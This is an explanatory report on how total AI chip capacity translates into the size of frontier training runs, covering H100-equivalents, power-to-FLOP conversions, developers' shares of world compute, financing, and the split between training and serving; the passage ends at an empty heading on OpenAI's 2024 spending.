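# From total AI computing capacity to the size of the largest training run

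## What is being measured, and the formula that connects it

Developers train and run modern AI systems on specialized processors called AI chips, housed by the hundreds of thousands in data centers. Total AI computing capacity is the combined processing rate of all the AI chips in the world. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations that one developer's chips perform to produce one model. Analysts can estimate total capacity fairly well because chip makers publish financial accounts. Developers of the leading models rarely disclose the size of their training runs, although it affects a new model's capabilities more directly than total capacity does.

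The world's stock of AI computing power and the size of the largest training run do not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the stock tripled in 2025. In a separate estimate, it found that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In any year, the largest run can grow faster than the stock, more slowly, or not at all, because a run uses only part of the stock for some months, and both the share and the duration can change.

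### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

AI chips are designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the chips run text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this for each batch of text. Serving users, or inference, is simpler because the parameters stay fixed and the chips only run the model forward, producing an answer token by token. The same chips can usually do either job, so a developer that uses more of them for inference has fewer left for training.

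The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, like liters and liters per second for water. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. People write large amounts in shorthand, so 5e26 means 5 followed by 26 zeros, which is roughly the size of the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4.

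Since chips differ widely in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that dominated in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100e. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2e15 FLOP/s.

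H100e measures theoretical computing power. A chip's actual performance also depends on its memory and its links to other chips, which can matter more than arithmetic for inference. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts one year's growth in the capacity to serve AI agents at 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. H100e is therefore a poor guide to how many users the world's chips can serve. It is a better guide to training capacity, though no training run reaches the theoretical maximum.

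### What belongs to a training run

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then shapes its behavior, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts. A scoring procedure grades the rollouts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Producing rollouts is the same kind of computation as serving users, but it counts as training here because the model learns from the result.

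The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that produce a particular model. It includes the rollouts but not earlier experiments, such as trials of new methods on smaller models. Sources differ on whether to include synthetic data, which is text that an existing model writes to serve as training material. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* counts it, along with rollouts, among the things a very large run would spend much of its computing on. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, budgets for it separately, and projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will spend about 20% of its computing on generating data and another 20% on training runs. On those numbers, counting synthetic data as part of the run would double the run's measured size.

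### Chips sold, chips running, power announced

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates their number, mostly from sellers' data. For Nvidia and AMD, it divides revenue by estimated prices; for Google, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs; and for Amazon, it starts from the size of the company's largest Trainium data centers. Epoch AI notes that most of the resulting 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

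The central estimate is about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. (The number of physical chips shipped was also around 20 million, which is a coincidence: many older and weaker chips offset the newest ones, which are two or more times as fast as an H100.)

Chips that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months. By late that year it took weeks, but Nvidia can also book a sale before the data-center operator takes delivery. Epoch AI therefore estimates operational capacity from earlier sales. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is about 16 million H100e if the lag is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two. The estimates differ this much because capacity is growing so fast. A stock that triples in a year grows by roughly 32% a quarter, so a one-quarter lag excludes about 24%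 of all the capacity ever sold. If the stock grew 10% a year, the same lag would exclude about 2%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) models the delay for Nvidia chips as half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter. That favors 16 million over 12 million but doesn't rule out the lower figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million H100e for global "capacity", but readers need to know which stock that number counts before comparing it with the others.

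Announced power is a much looser quantity, because companies describe planned data centers in gigawatts (GW), often years before the chips arrive. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was a 240-megawatt facility with plans for 1.2 GW when Epoch AI described it, and the developer Crusoe was building a 1.8 GW project in Wyoming with a design that could grow to 10 GW. Only operational capacity belongs in a calculation of what a developer can train now.

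### The identity

The size of a run follows from five quantities:

run size (FLOP) = world operational peak FLOP/s × developer share × run fraction × utilization × seconds

The developer share is the fraction of the world's operational capacity that one developer can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them. The run fraction is the fraction of those chips that works on the run while it is under way. Utilization is the useful FLOP that the run performs divided by the peak FLOP its chips could have performed in the same time. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data, for one another and for repairs. Epoch AI found values between 17% and 55% in past training runs, including an estimated 34% for GPT-4.

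One H100e running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilization performs about 5e21 useful FLOP. If all 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 had worked on a single model for 100 days, the run would have used about 8e28 FLOP, some 160 times as much as Grok 4. That ratio is a little too high because xAI trained Grok 4 when the world stock was smaller. Even so, the developer share and the run fraction must account for most of the gap. If they were 10% and 50%, round numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic, the run would use about 4e27 FLOP.

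The multiplication also works only if the chips can be joined into one run. They must either share a campus, meaning a single site with its own local network, or sit on several campuses linked well enough to train one model together. A developer with 1.6 million H100e spread evenly over eight distant sites could perform about 8e27 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization if it can join them all, but 1e27 if it can use only one site. Its share of world capacity is the same in both cases. The size of single sites should therefore be tracked separately, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or a little more than tripled each year.

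### Growth rates multiply

Since the identity is a product, so is its rate of change:

growth of the run = growth of the stock × growth of the share × growth of the run fraction × growth of utilization × growth of the run's length

Each term is the ratio of one year's value to the previous year's, so a factor that doesn't change contributes 1. Dean uses the first two terms in his forecast. The world stock grows 2.25 times a year and a leading company's share grows 1.5 times, which gives that company about 3.4 times as much computing capacity each year. Its largest run grows at the same rate only if the other three factors don't change.

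Suppose the world stock triples. If the developer's share also rises by a third and its run lasts a quarter longer, the run grows fivefold. If the share and the length stay the same but the developer halves the run fraction, perhaps because paying users need the chips, the run grows by 50%. If the developer instead cuts the run fraction to a third of its earlier value, the run does not grow at all. A run can outgrow the world stock only while at least one of the other factors is rising.

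For some years, the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of computing power. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI, against five times a year for frontier training runs since 2020. The periods do not match exactly and the first figure omits other makers' chips, but something other than the stock must have contributed roughly another doubling each year. Longer training explains part of the difference. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that traces about 40% of the growth in training computation to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training. The concentration of chips in single systems also contributed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to larger individual systems, which by then held more than 100,000 chips.

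These factors cannot keep growing indefinitely. A share, a run fraction or a utilization rate cannot exceed 100%, so one that starts at 10% can double only three times. Run length has a softer limit. In its 2024 forecast of training through 2030, Epoch AI thought runs longer than a year were unlikely, because developers want to adopt better methods as they appear. Over a long enough period, growth in the largest run therefore has to come from growth in the stock.

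Growth in computing capacity can mean growth in the capacity added each quarter or growth in the accumulated stock, which is what the identity uses. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The stock can grow at a different rate. If it has just tripled in a year, two thirds of it is new, and if the next year's additions are 2.5 times as large, the stock grows by a factor of about 2.7. Its annual growth factor approaches 2.5 only if additions keep growing at that rate.

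### From gigawatts to FLOP

Power is often the only figure a company discloses, which makes the conversion from gigawatts worth following step by step. Epoch AI worked through one for a hypothetical 10 GW training run divided among 23 sites. It starts from the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs rated at 132 kilowatts. Other computing equipment adds 10%, and cooling and power distribution multiply the result by 1.35, for about 196 kilowatts per rack. Ten gigawatts can then supply around 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. Each rack has a peak of 3.6e17 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the whole system reaches about 2e22. At 30% utilization for 100 days:

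2e22 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 5e28 FLOP

One gigawatt of the same hardware would yield a tenth of that, about 5e27 FLOP. The size of the imagined model and its training data give a similar total for 10 GW. The model uses 4 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which at six FLOP per parameter per token comes to 4.8e28 FLOP. The 10 GW system amounts to a little over 9 million H100e, between 60% and 80% of all the AI computing capacity running in the world at the end of 2025.

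The rule of 5e27 FLOP per gigawatt depends on the chip and on what "power" includes. Epoch AI's sales database counts only the chips' rated power, but a working data center draws about twice as much. IT power covers the servers and networking equipment, and facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The table uses power figures from Epoch AI's 10 GW design, its 2024 forecast and its documentation of chip users, with a 100-day training run at 30% utilization.

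| Hardware | Power counted | H100e per megawatt | FLOP from 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Facility | about 590 | 3.0e27 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Facility | about 930 | 4.8e27 |
| Mix of Nvidia chips, end of 2025 | IT | about 945 | 4.8e27 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | IT | about 750 | 3.9e27 |

The second and third rows agree only because two differences cancel. The mixed fleet contains older, less efficient chips, but its power figure excludes cooling. When a company doesn't specify whether it means IT power or facility power, the uncertainty can be large. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, assuming OpenAI meant IT power, or just over 1 million if it meant facility power.

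### Eight bits or sixteen

A chip does arithmetic faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. An H100's peak is about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 2e15 in 8-bit, so the same chip can appear in two forecasts with peak ratings that differ by a factor of two.

Utilization has to change along with the peak, or the estimate will be wrong. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit arithmetic on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, for about 4e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is a utilization of 40% against the 16-bit peak, or 20% against the 8-bit peak. Applying the 8-bit peak and the usual 30% utilization to Meta's cluster would give about 6e25 FLOP, 50% more than the chips actually performed.

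Counts of H100e mostly don't depend on the precision used to compare chips, because most chips speed up in proportion as the number of bits falls. Dean defines the unit by operations multiplied by bit width, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations alone, and the two definitions usually give similar totals. Converting those counts to FLOP produces larger differences. Dean rates an H100 at 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit and assumes 40% utilization, so a million H100e would yield about 3.5e27 FLOP in 100 days. With the 8-bit peak and 30% utilization, the same million would yield 5.1e27. Nearly all of this gap comes from the choice of precision and the achieved rate per chip, rather than from a disagreement about chips or run lengths.

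The same problem can affect growth rates. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training may get up to twice the FLOP from the same chips, so that year the compute used in its training runs will seem to grow faster than its stock of chips. The gain recurs only if precision falls again, and Epoch AI sees little room for that now that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

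## The share of world capacity that one developer can use

The developer share includes rented chips, which matters because hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from these companies and from specialists such as CoreWeave. xAI was the only frontier developer among the owners covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

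### Owners and users

A company that owns a lot of chips may have far fewer available for its own frontier models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Its finance chief said around half of its machine-learning capacity that year went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Meta owned about 10% of the world total but used much of it for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which build the two companies' leading models, share the chips with these other businesses.

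A developer can train models on chips that another company owns, as the data center Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, shows. xAI built it and trained models there. By 2026 xAI had become SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX, and in May of that year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, about 276,000 H100e, and part of the newer Colossus 2. The deal didn't change how many chips SpaceX owned, but it left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million H100e of SpaceX's 1.4 million. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic additional capacity equal to almost a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025. An estimate of what each developer could train should now count the rented chips as part of Anthropic's capacity.

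Records of who uses a data center therefore need dates. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists owners and users separately, but it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in the rows for 2024 and early 2025, more than a year before Anthropic started using it. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs (about 280,000 H100e) from SpaceX starting in October 2026, even though it owns more AI chips than anyone else.

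### Models that cloud companies serve

A developer that rents chips can usually move them between training and serving users. Some cloud companies also run developers' models on their own platforms and sell access to them, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models and Amazon and Google do with Anthropic's. The developer may not be able to move the chips used for this to training, and analysts disagree about whether to count them as part of the developer's capacity.

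OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for the chips that cloud companies use to serve their models. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used this way, and before 2026 it booked only 20% of the revenue. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, it has received no share. Anthropic pays for the chips, books the full revenue and records the cloud companies' share as an expense. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, so it leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total but includes them in Anthropic's. Including Microsoft's chips might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that the chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's capacity.

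Either definition of a developer's capacity gives the same training run size, as long as the run fraction uses the same definition. If OpenAI has 1.7 million H100e of its own and Microsoft uses another 0.4 million to serve OpenAI's models, a run on 500,000 H100e takes up 29% of the smaller total or 24% of the larger one. The calculation goes wrong only if someone takes the larger total from one source and the 29% from another.

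### From gigawatts and dollars to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its total capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures to computing power, Epoch AI assumes that the power OpenAI added each year went to the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling a few months earlier. The assumption is reasonable because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips and its contracts run for several years, so it keeps older chips while adding new ones.

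An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1,275 watts. Networking and other computing equipment add around 14%, bringing the total to 1,453 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 H100s. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts with the same equipment included, but its peak rate equals that of 2.53 H100s, so one megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly three chips of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, for every two Blackwells. That mix averages about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.8 million H100e for 1.9 GW. The full model also includes chips older than Hopper and allows for errors in the power figure. Its central estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

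OpenAI's spending can be used to check the capacity estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides it by the price of renting one H100e for a year. For the end of 2025 this gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with estimates of 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. This difference affects the growth rate more than the current total. OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of about 4.5 in 2025 based on the power estimates, but only about 3.2 based on the spending estimates.

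Anthropic has published no power figures, so Epoch AI relies on a guess by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. About half of that power probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Anthropic's Nvidia chips and TPUs. Allowing for this mix, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e. OpenAI had a motive to make its competitor look small, so Epoch AI widens the error range. Amazon's sites offer some independent support for the estimate, since one campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e that Amazon had built for Anthropic.

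Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet according to the memo it had about 74% as much power. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's chips. The two companies may also have counted different things.

It is hard to estimate how many of their parent companies' chips Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that 69% of them were running. It then guesses that DeepMind's work, including serving Gemini, used 35% of the half that went to Google Cloud and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta Superintelligence Labs gets about 52% of Meta's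 running chips, a figure based on analysts' estimates and Meta's public statements about its priorities. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips are in its two main data centers.

The table combines end-2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with end-2024 estimates from the explorer's documentation. The last column assumes an operational world stock of 16 million H100e.

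| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval, 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Share of world, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5× | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8× | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7× | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0× | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0× | 4% |
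| Sum of central estimates | 1.47 | 6.13 | | 4.2× | 38% |

If chips take two quarters to install and the operational stock was only 12 million, OpenAI's share would be about 15% instead of 11%. This is why Epoch AI gives a range of 10% to 15%. Epoch AI also concluded in May 2026 that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's capacity. Under the longer delay, their combined share is about 47%. Dividing the table's total by 12 million gives 51% because that total doesn't account for the delay also leaving fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips running.

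The estimated world total can also change when analysts get new information. In March 2026, Amazon's disclosures led Epoch AI to cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The revision removed about 0.7 million H100e, more than SpaceXAI's entire capacity. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%.

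If the operational stock tripled in 2025, as the number of H100e sold did, the five developers' combined share rose from about 27% to 38% that year. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI describes the range it used for DeepMind's share of Google's chips in 2024 as "a fairly unprincipled guess". Anthropic's 5.7-fold growth is the ratio of a 2025 estimate based on power to a 2024 estimate based on spending. For OpenAI in 2024, spending gave a higher estimate than power, so it is hard to know how much of Anthropic's apparent growth comes from the change of method.

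### The headroom argument

Epoch AI calls the capacity that the leading developers don't yet use their headroom, and argues that they could take up most of it within a few years. The argument has five steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic together use about 20% of the world's operational capacity.
2. Their capacity grows fourfold each year, while the world's grows threefold.
3. They can keep this up for several years because they have the money and can get the chips.
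4. Their share therefore grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.
5. From then on, their capacity can grow only about as fast as the world's, unless the world starts building much faster.

The fourth step is compound growth. After *t* years the share is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which passes 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. Five developers that together begin with 38% and grow at the same rates would reach 80% sooner, in about two and a half years.

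The last step depends on what faster construction would cost. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70% in 2025, while newly installed capacity grew 2.7 times, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much capacity as in 2024. Even if capacity per dollar kept rising at that rate, spending would have to grow about 2.5 times a year for new capacity to grow fourfold a year. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, which is almost 1% of gross world product. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 2.5 times a year, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up the economy dramatically.

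Progress would not necessarily stop when the headroom ran out. The stock of chips can keep growing for years even if annual spending stays flat, and newer chips do more work for the same money. But one of the reasons a leading developer's largest run had been growing faster than the world's stock would no longer apply.

### How sensitive the dates are

The timing depends on the gap between two growth rates, and a small error in either can move the dates by years. These figures all start from a 20% share:

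| Leaders' annual growth | World's annual growth | Years to 40% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 3.2× | 3× | 10.7 | 21.5 |

The bottom row uses the growth rate that OpenAI's spending implies for 2025. If that rate is right and applies to both leaders, the headroom lasts two decades. The middle rows use the 2.6-fold growth in world capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, which was already below the threefold rate in the argument.

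The record of the leaders' growth is also very short. OpenAI has disclosed three year-end figures, apparently rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. A reported 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so its power could have grown by a factor of about 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024. The tripling in 2025 is more certain because rounding matters less for larger numbers.

Spending data extend the record into 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. Better chips normally make capacity grow faster than spending, but the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so some of the extra money bought no extra computing. The leading developers are probably still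 gaining share, but the 2026 figures don't establish that their capacity, measured in H100e, is growing fourfold a year.

### Whether the leaders can pay

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic financed chips and data centers that it couldn't have bought from its own income. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project.

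Most of the debt pays for chips. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for this deal. The company buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If the payments stop, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. It has also promised to cover remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no guarantee and is repaid last. A similar arrangement raised about $15.2 billion for five data-center projects, with Google guaranteeing some of the rent.

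Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The evidence is good for this deal, since investors made many of the commitments before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But they lent only 13% of the money for chips without a guarantee from Broadcom, so the deal is as much evidence of Broadcom's credit as of Anthropic's. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and its financial partners plan to support more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. If they financed it all on the same terms, Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of debt, and lenders might value that guarantee less than the first one.

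Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing show that it is relying on future sales to meet its spending commitments. By November 2026 it had committed to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It can cover the roughly $70 billion due within 12 months from its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Later payments will be harder to cover. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the five computing deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year.

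That revenue has to keep growing quickly, but its growth has started to slow. Revenue rose about 2.5 times from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by a little under half in the third, to $17 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss, though it would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for a donation program. If revenue kept growing by nearly half each quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year, enough to match fourfold growth in computing. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearing saturation. In that case, the company could struggle to pay for what it has ordered.

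OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly too, from an annual rate of $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The hyperscalers, which build the data centers, have less room to spend than they did. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If they cut back, the world's capacity would grow more slowly, and it isn't clear whether the leaders' share would rise or fall.

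### Who else wants the chips

The leaders' share can rise only if everyone else takes a smaller part of the new supply. In the first year of Epoch AI's example, the world adds 200 chips for every 100 it already has. OpenAI and Anthropic go from 20 chips to 80, taking 30% of the new ones. By the fifth year they need about 95% of the new chips, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Chinese companies and every other buyer would have to share the remaining 5%. This seems very unlikely, because several of those buyers own the data centers and have their own frontier models. The leaders' growth would therefore probably slow well before they reached 80% of the world's chips.

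Prices already suggest strong competition for computing capacity. Google's deal with SpaceX works out at roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.30 to $1.60 for three-year contracts in August 2025. Anthropic normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customer demand exceeded its supply in 2026, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term agreements. A less successful developer might not have been able to afford this. SpaceX's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic shows that chips can also move to another frontier developer that has more use for them.

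Long-term orders give the leaders some protection from this competition. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW from Amazon. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* describes demand from Anthropic for another 5 GW of Broadcom's chips in the following year and 10 GW the year after, and from OpenAI for more than 5 GW in Broadcom's 2028 fiscal year. These chips are not yet running, but production is rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Those third-quarter shipments exceeded OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

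Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could leave fewer of the world's chips for the leading developers. A cloud company can serve a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without involving OpenAI or Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks demand for such models may be surging. Revenue is a poor measure of how many chips these models use. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but other companies can run their open models without paying them, and those that do pay often pay lower prices. No one has published a good estimate of how much of the world's capacity serves open-weight models, so it is hard to say how much of the supposed headroom they already occupy.

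## How a developer divides its computing between users, experiments and one training run

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Training one model on all of them for 100 days at 30% utilization would have used about 9e27 FLOP, roughly 18 times as much as Grok 4's training run. No developer is known to train this way, because developers also need chips to serve users and test ideas for later models. Developers don't publish their run fractions, so the best available evidence comes from those that disclose how much they spend on computing and for what purpose.

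### Serving, research and the final run

Accounts usually separate the cost of serving users, including those who pay nothing, from the cost of research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) divide R&D computing into the final training runs of released models and everything else: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models the company trains but never releases.

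Rollouts are inference done for training. Sorting a developer's chips by the kind of calculation they perform would therefore count rollouts as serving users and underestimate the computing used for training.

Generating synthetic data can take as much compute as training on it. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of training through 2030 gives an example. A model with N parameters normally needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token. Suppose that using ten times as much compute per token, or 20N FLOP, lets it write as well as a model trained with ten times as much compute. The larger model trained on this text, with ten times the training compute, has only about 3.2 times as many parameters, because developers put part of any extra compute into more data. Training it therefore takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N FLOP, per token. The two amounts are nearly equal, so counting both roughly doubles the size of the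 run.

A developer may train a large model partly to produce data for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's, and there is no agreed answer.

Anthropic counts its engineers' use of Claude to write code as an R&D cost, although the chips are only running a finished model. Some companies put the cost of serving free users in a third category, marketing. A very large run counts as exploration if it fails or if the company doesn't release the model, so a developer with a low figure for final runs may still have done other large runs that year.

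### The argument for spending most computing on training

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI gave a simple argument that training should take most of a developer's capacity. It reasoned that a developer should use comparable amounts of computing to train a model and to serve it. If training compute grows fourfold each year, about 80% of the total then goes to training new models.

Epoch AI offers the claim about comparable amounts as a heuristic, but a simple argument supports it. A developer can get better answers by training a better model or by letting the model do more computing for each answer. Suppose a tenfold increase in one can make up for a tenfold cut in the other. Using 100 units of computing for training and 1 for serving then gives the same quality as using 10 for each, but takes 101 units in total instead of 20. Under this assumption, an equal split uses the least computing. If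 1% more training saved only 0.5% of serving, the best plan would use half as much computing for training as for serving. Substituting serving for training also has limits, since extra computing per answer usually stops helping after a ten- to hundredfold increase.

The 80% comes from adding growth. Call the compute that trained last year's model T. Serving that model this year also costs T, while training its successor costs 4T. The training share is

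4T / (4T + T) = 4/5 = 80%

Epoch AI's footnote first assigns one quarter of the total to serving and three quarters to training, then concludes that the split is 20% and 80%. The second split fits the assumption that training grows fourfold. The first would be right if the developer's total computing were 4T, but that would leave only 3T for the new model, so training would grow threefold.

More generally, if training grows by a factor g and serving costs s times as much as last year's training, the training share is g / (g + s). This makes it easy to see what happens when growth slows or users want more:

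| Growth in training | Serving equals last year's training | Serving is twice that | Serving is four times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 83% | 71% | 56% |
| 4× | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 2× | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| None | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A developer in a steady state would split its computing evenly between training and serving users. The high training share depends on each new model being much larger than the one users currently have. A surge in demand lowers the share, as slower growth does. If serving uses four times as much computing as last year's training did, the share falls to 50% even though training still grows fourfold.

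The formula also treats "training" as a single activity. If training includes experiments, the 80% covers all R&D computing, and one run gets only part of it. If a tenth of R&D computing went to final runs, those runs would use 8% of the developer's total computing.

Epoch AI nevertheless applied the 80% to a single run when it estimated how much power one could use. It assumed that the largest company would have 33% of the power for AI data centers and could devote up to 80% of that share to one run, or 26% of the total. Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that this assumes most of the company's resources go into one training cluster that might serve users later. That could happen if a company opens a very large data center before its customers need it, but the equal-allocation argument doesn't support this assumption about timing.

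### How OpenAI spent its computing budget in 2024

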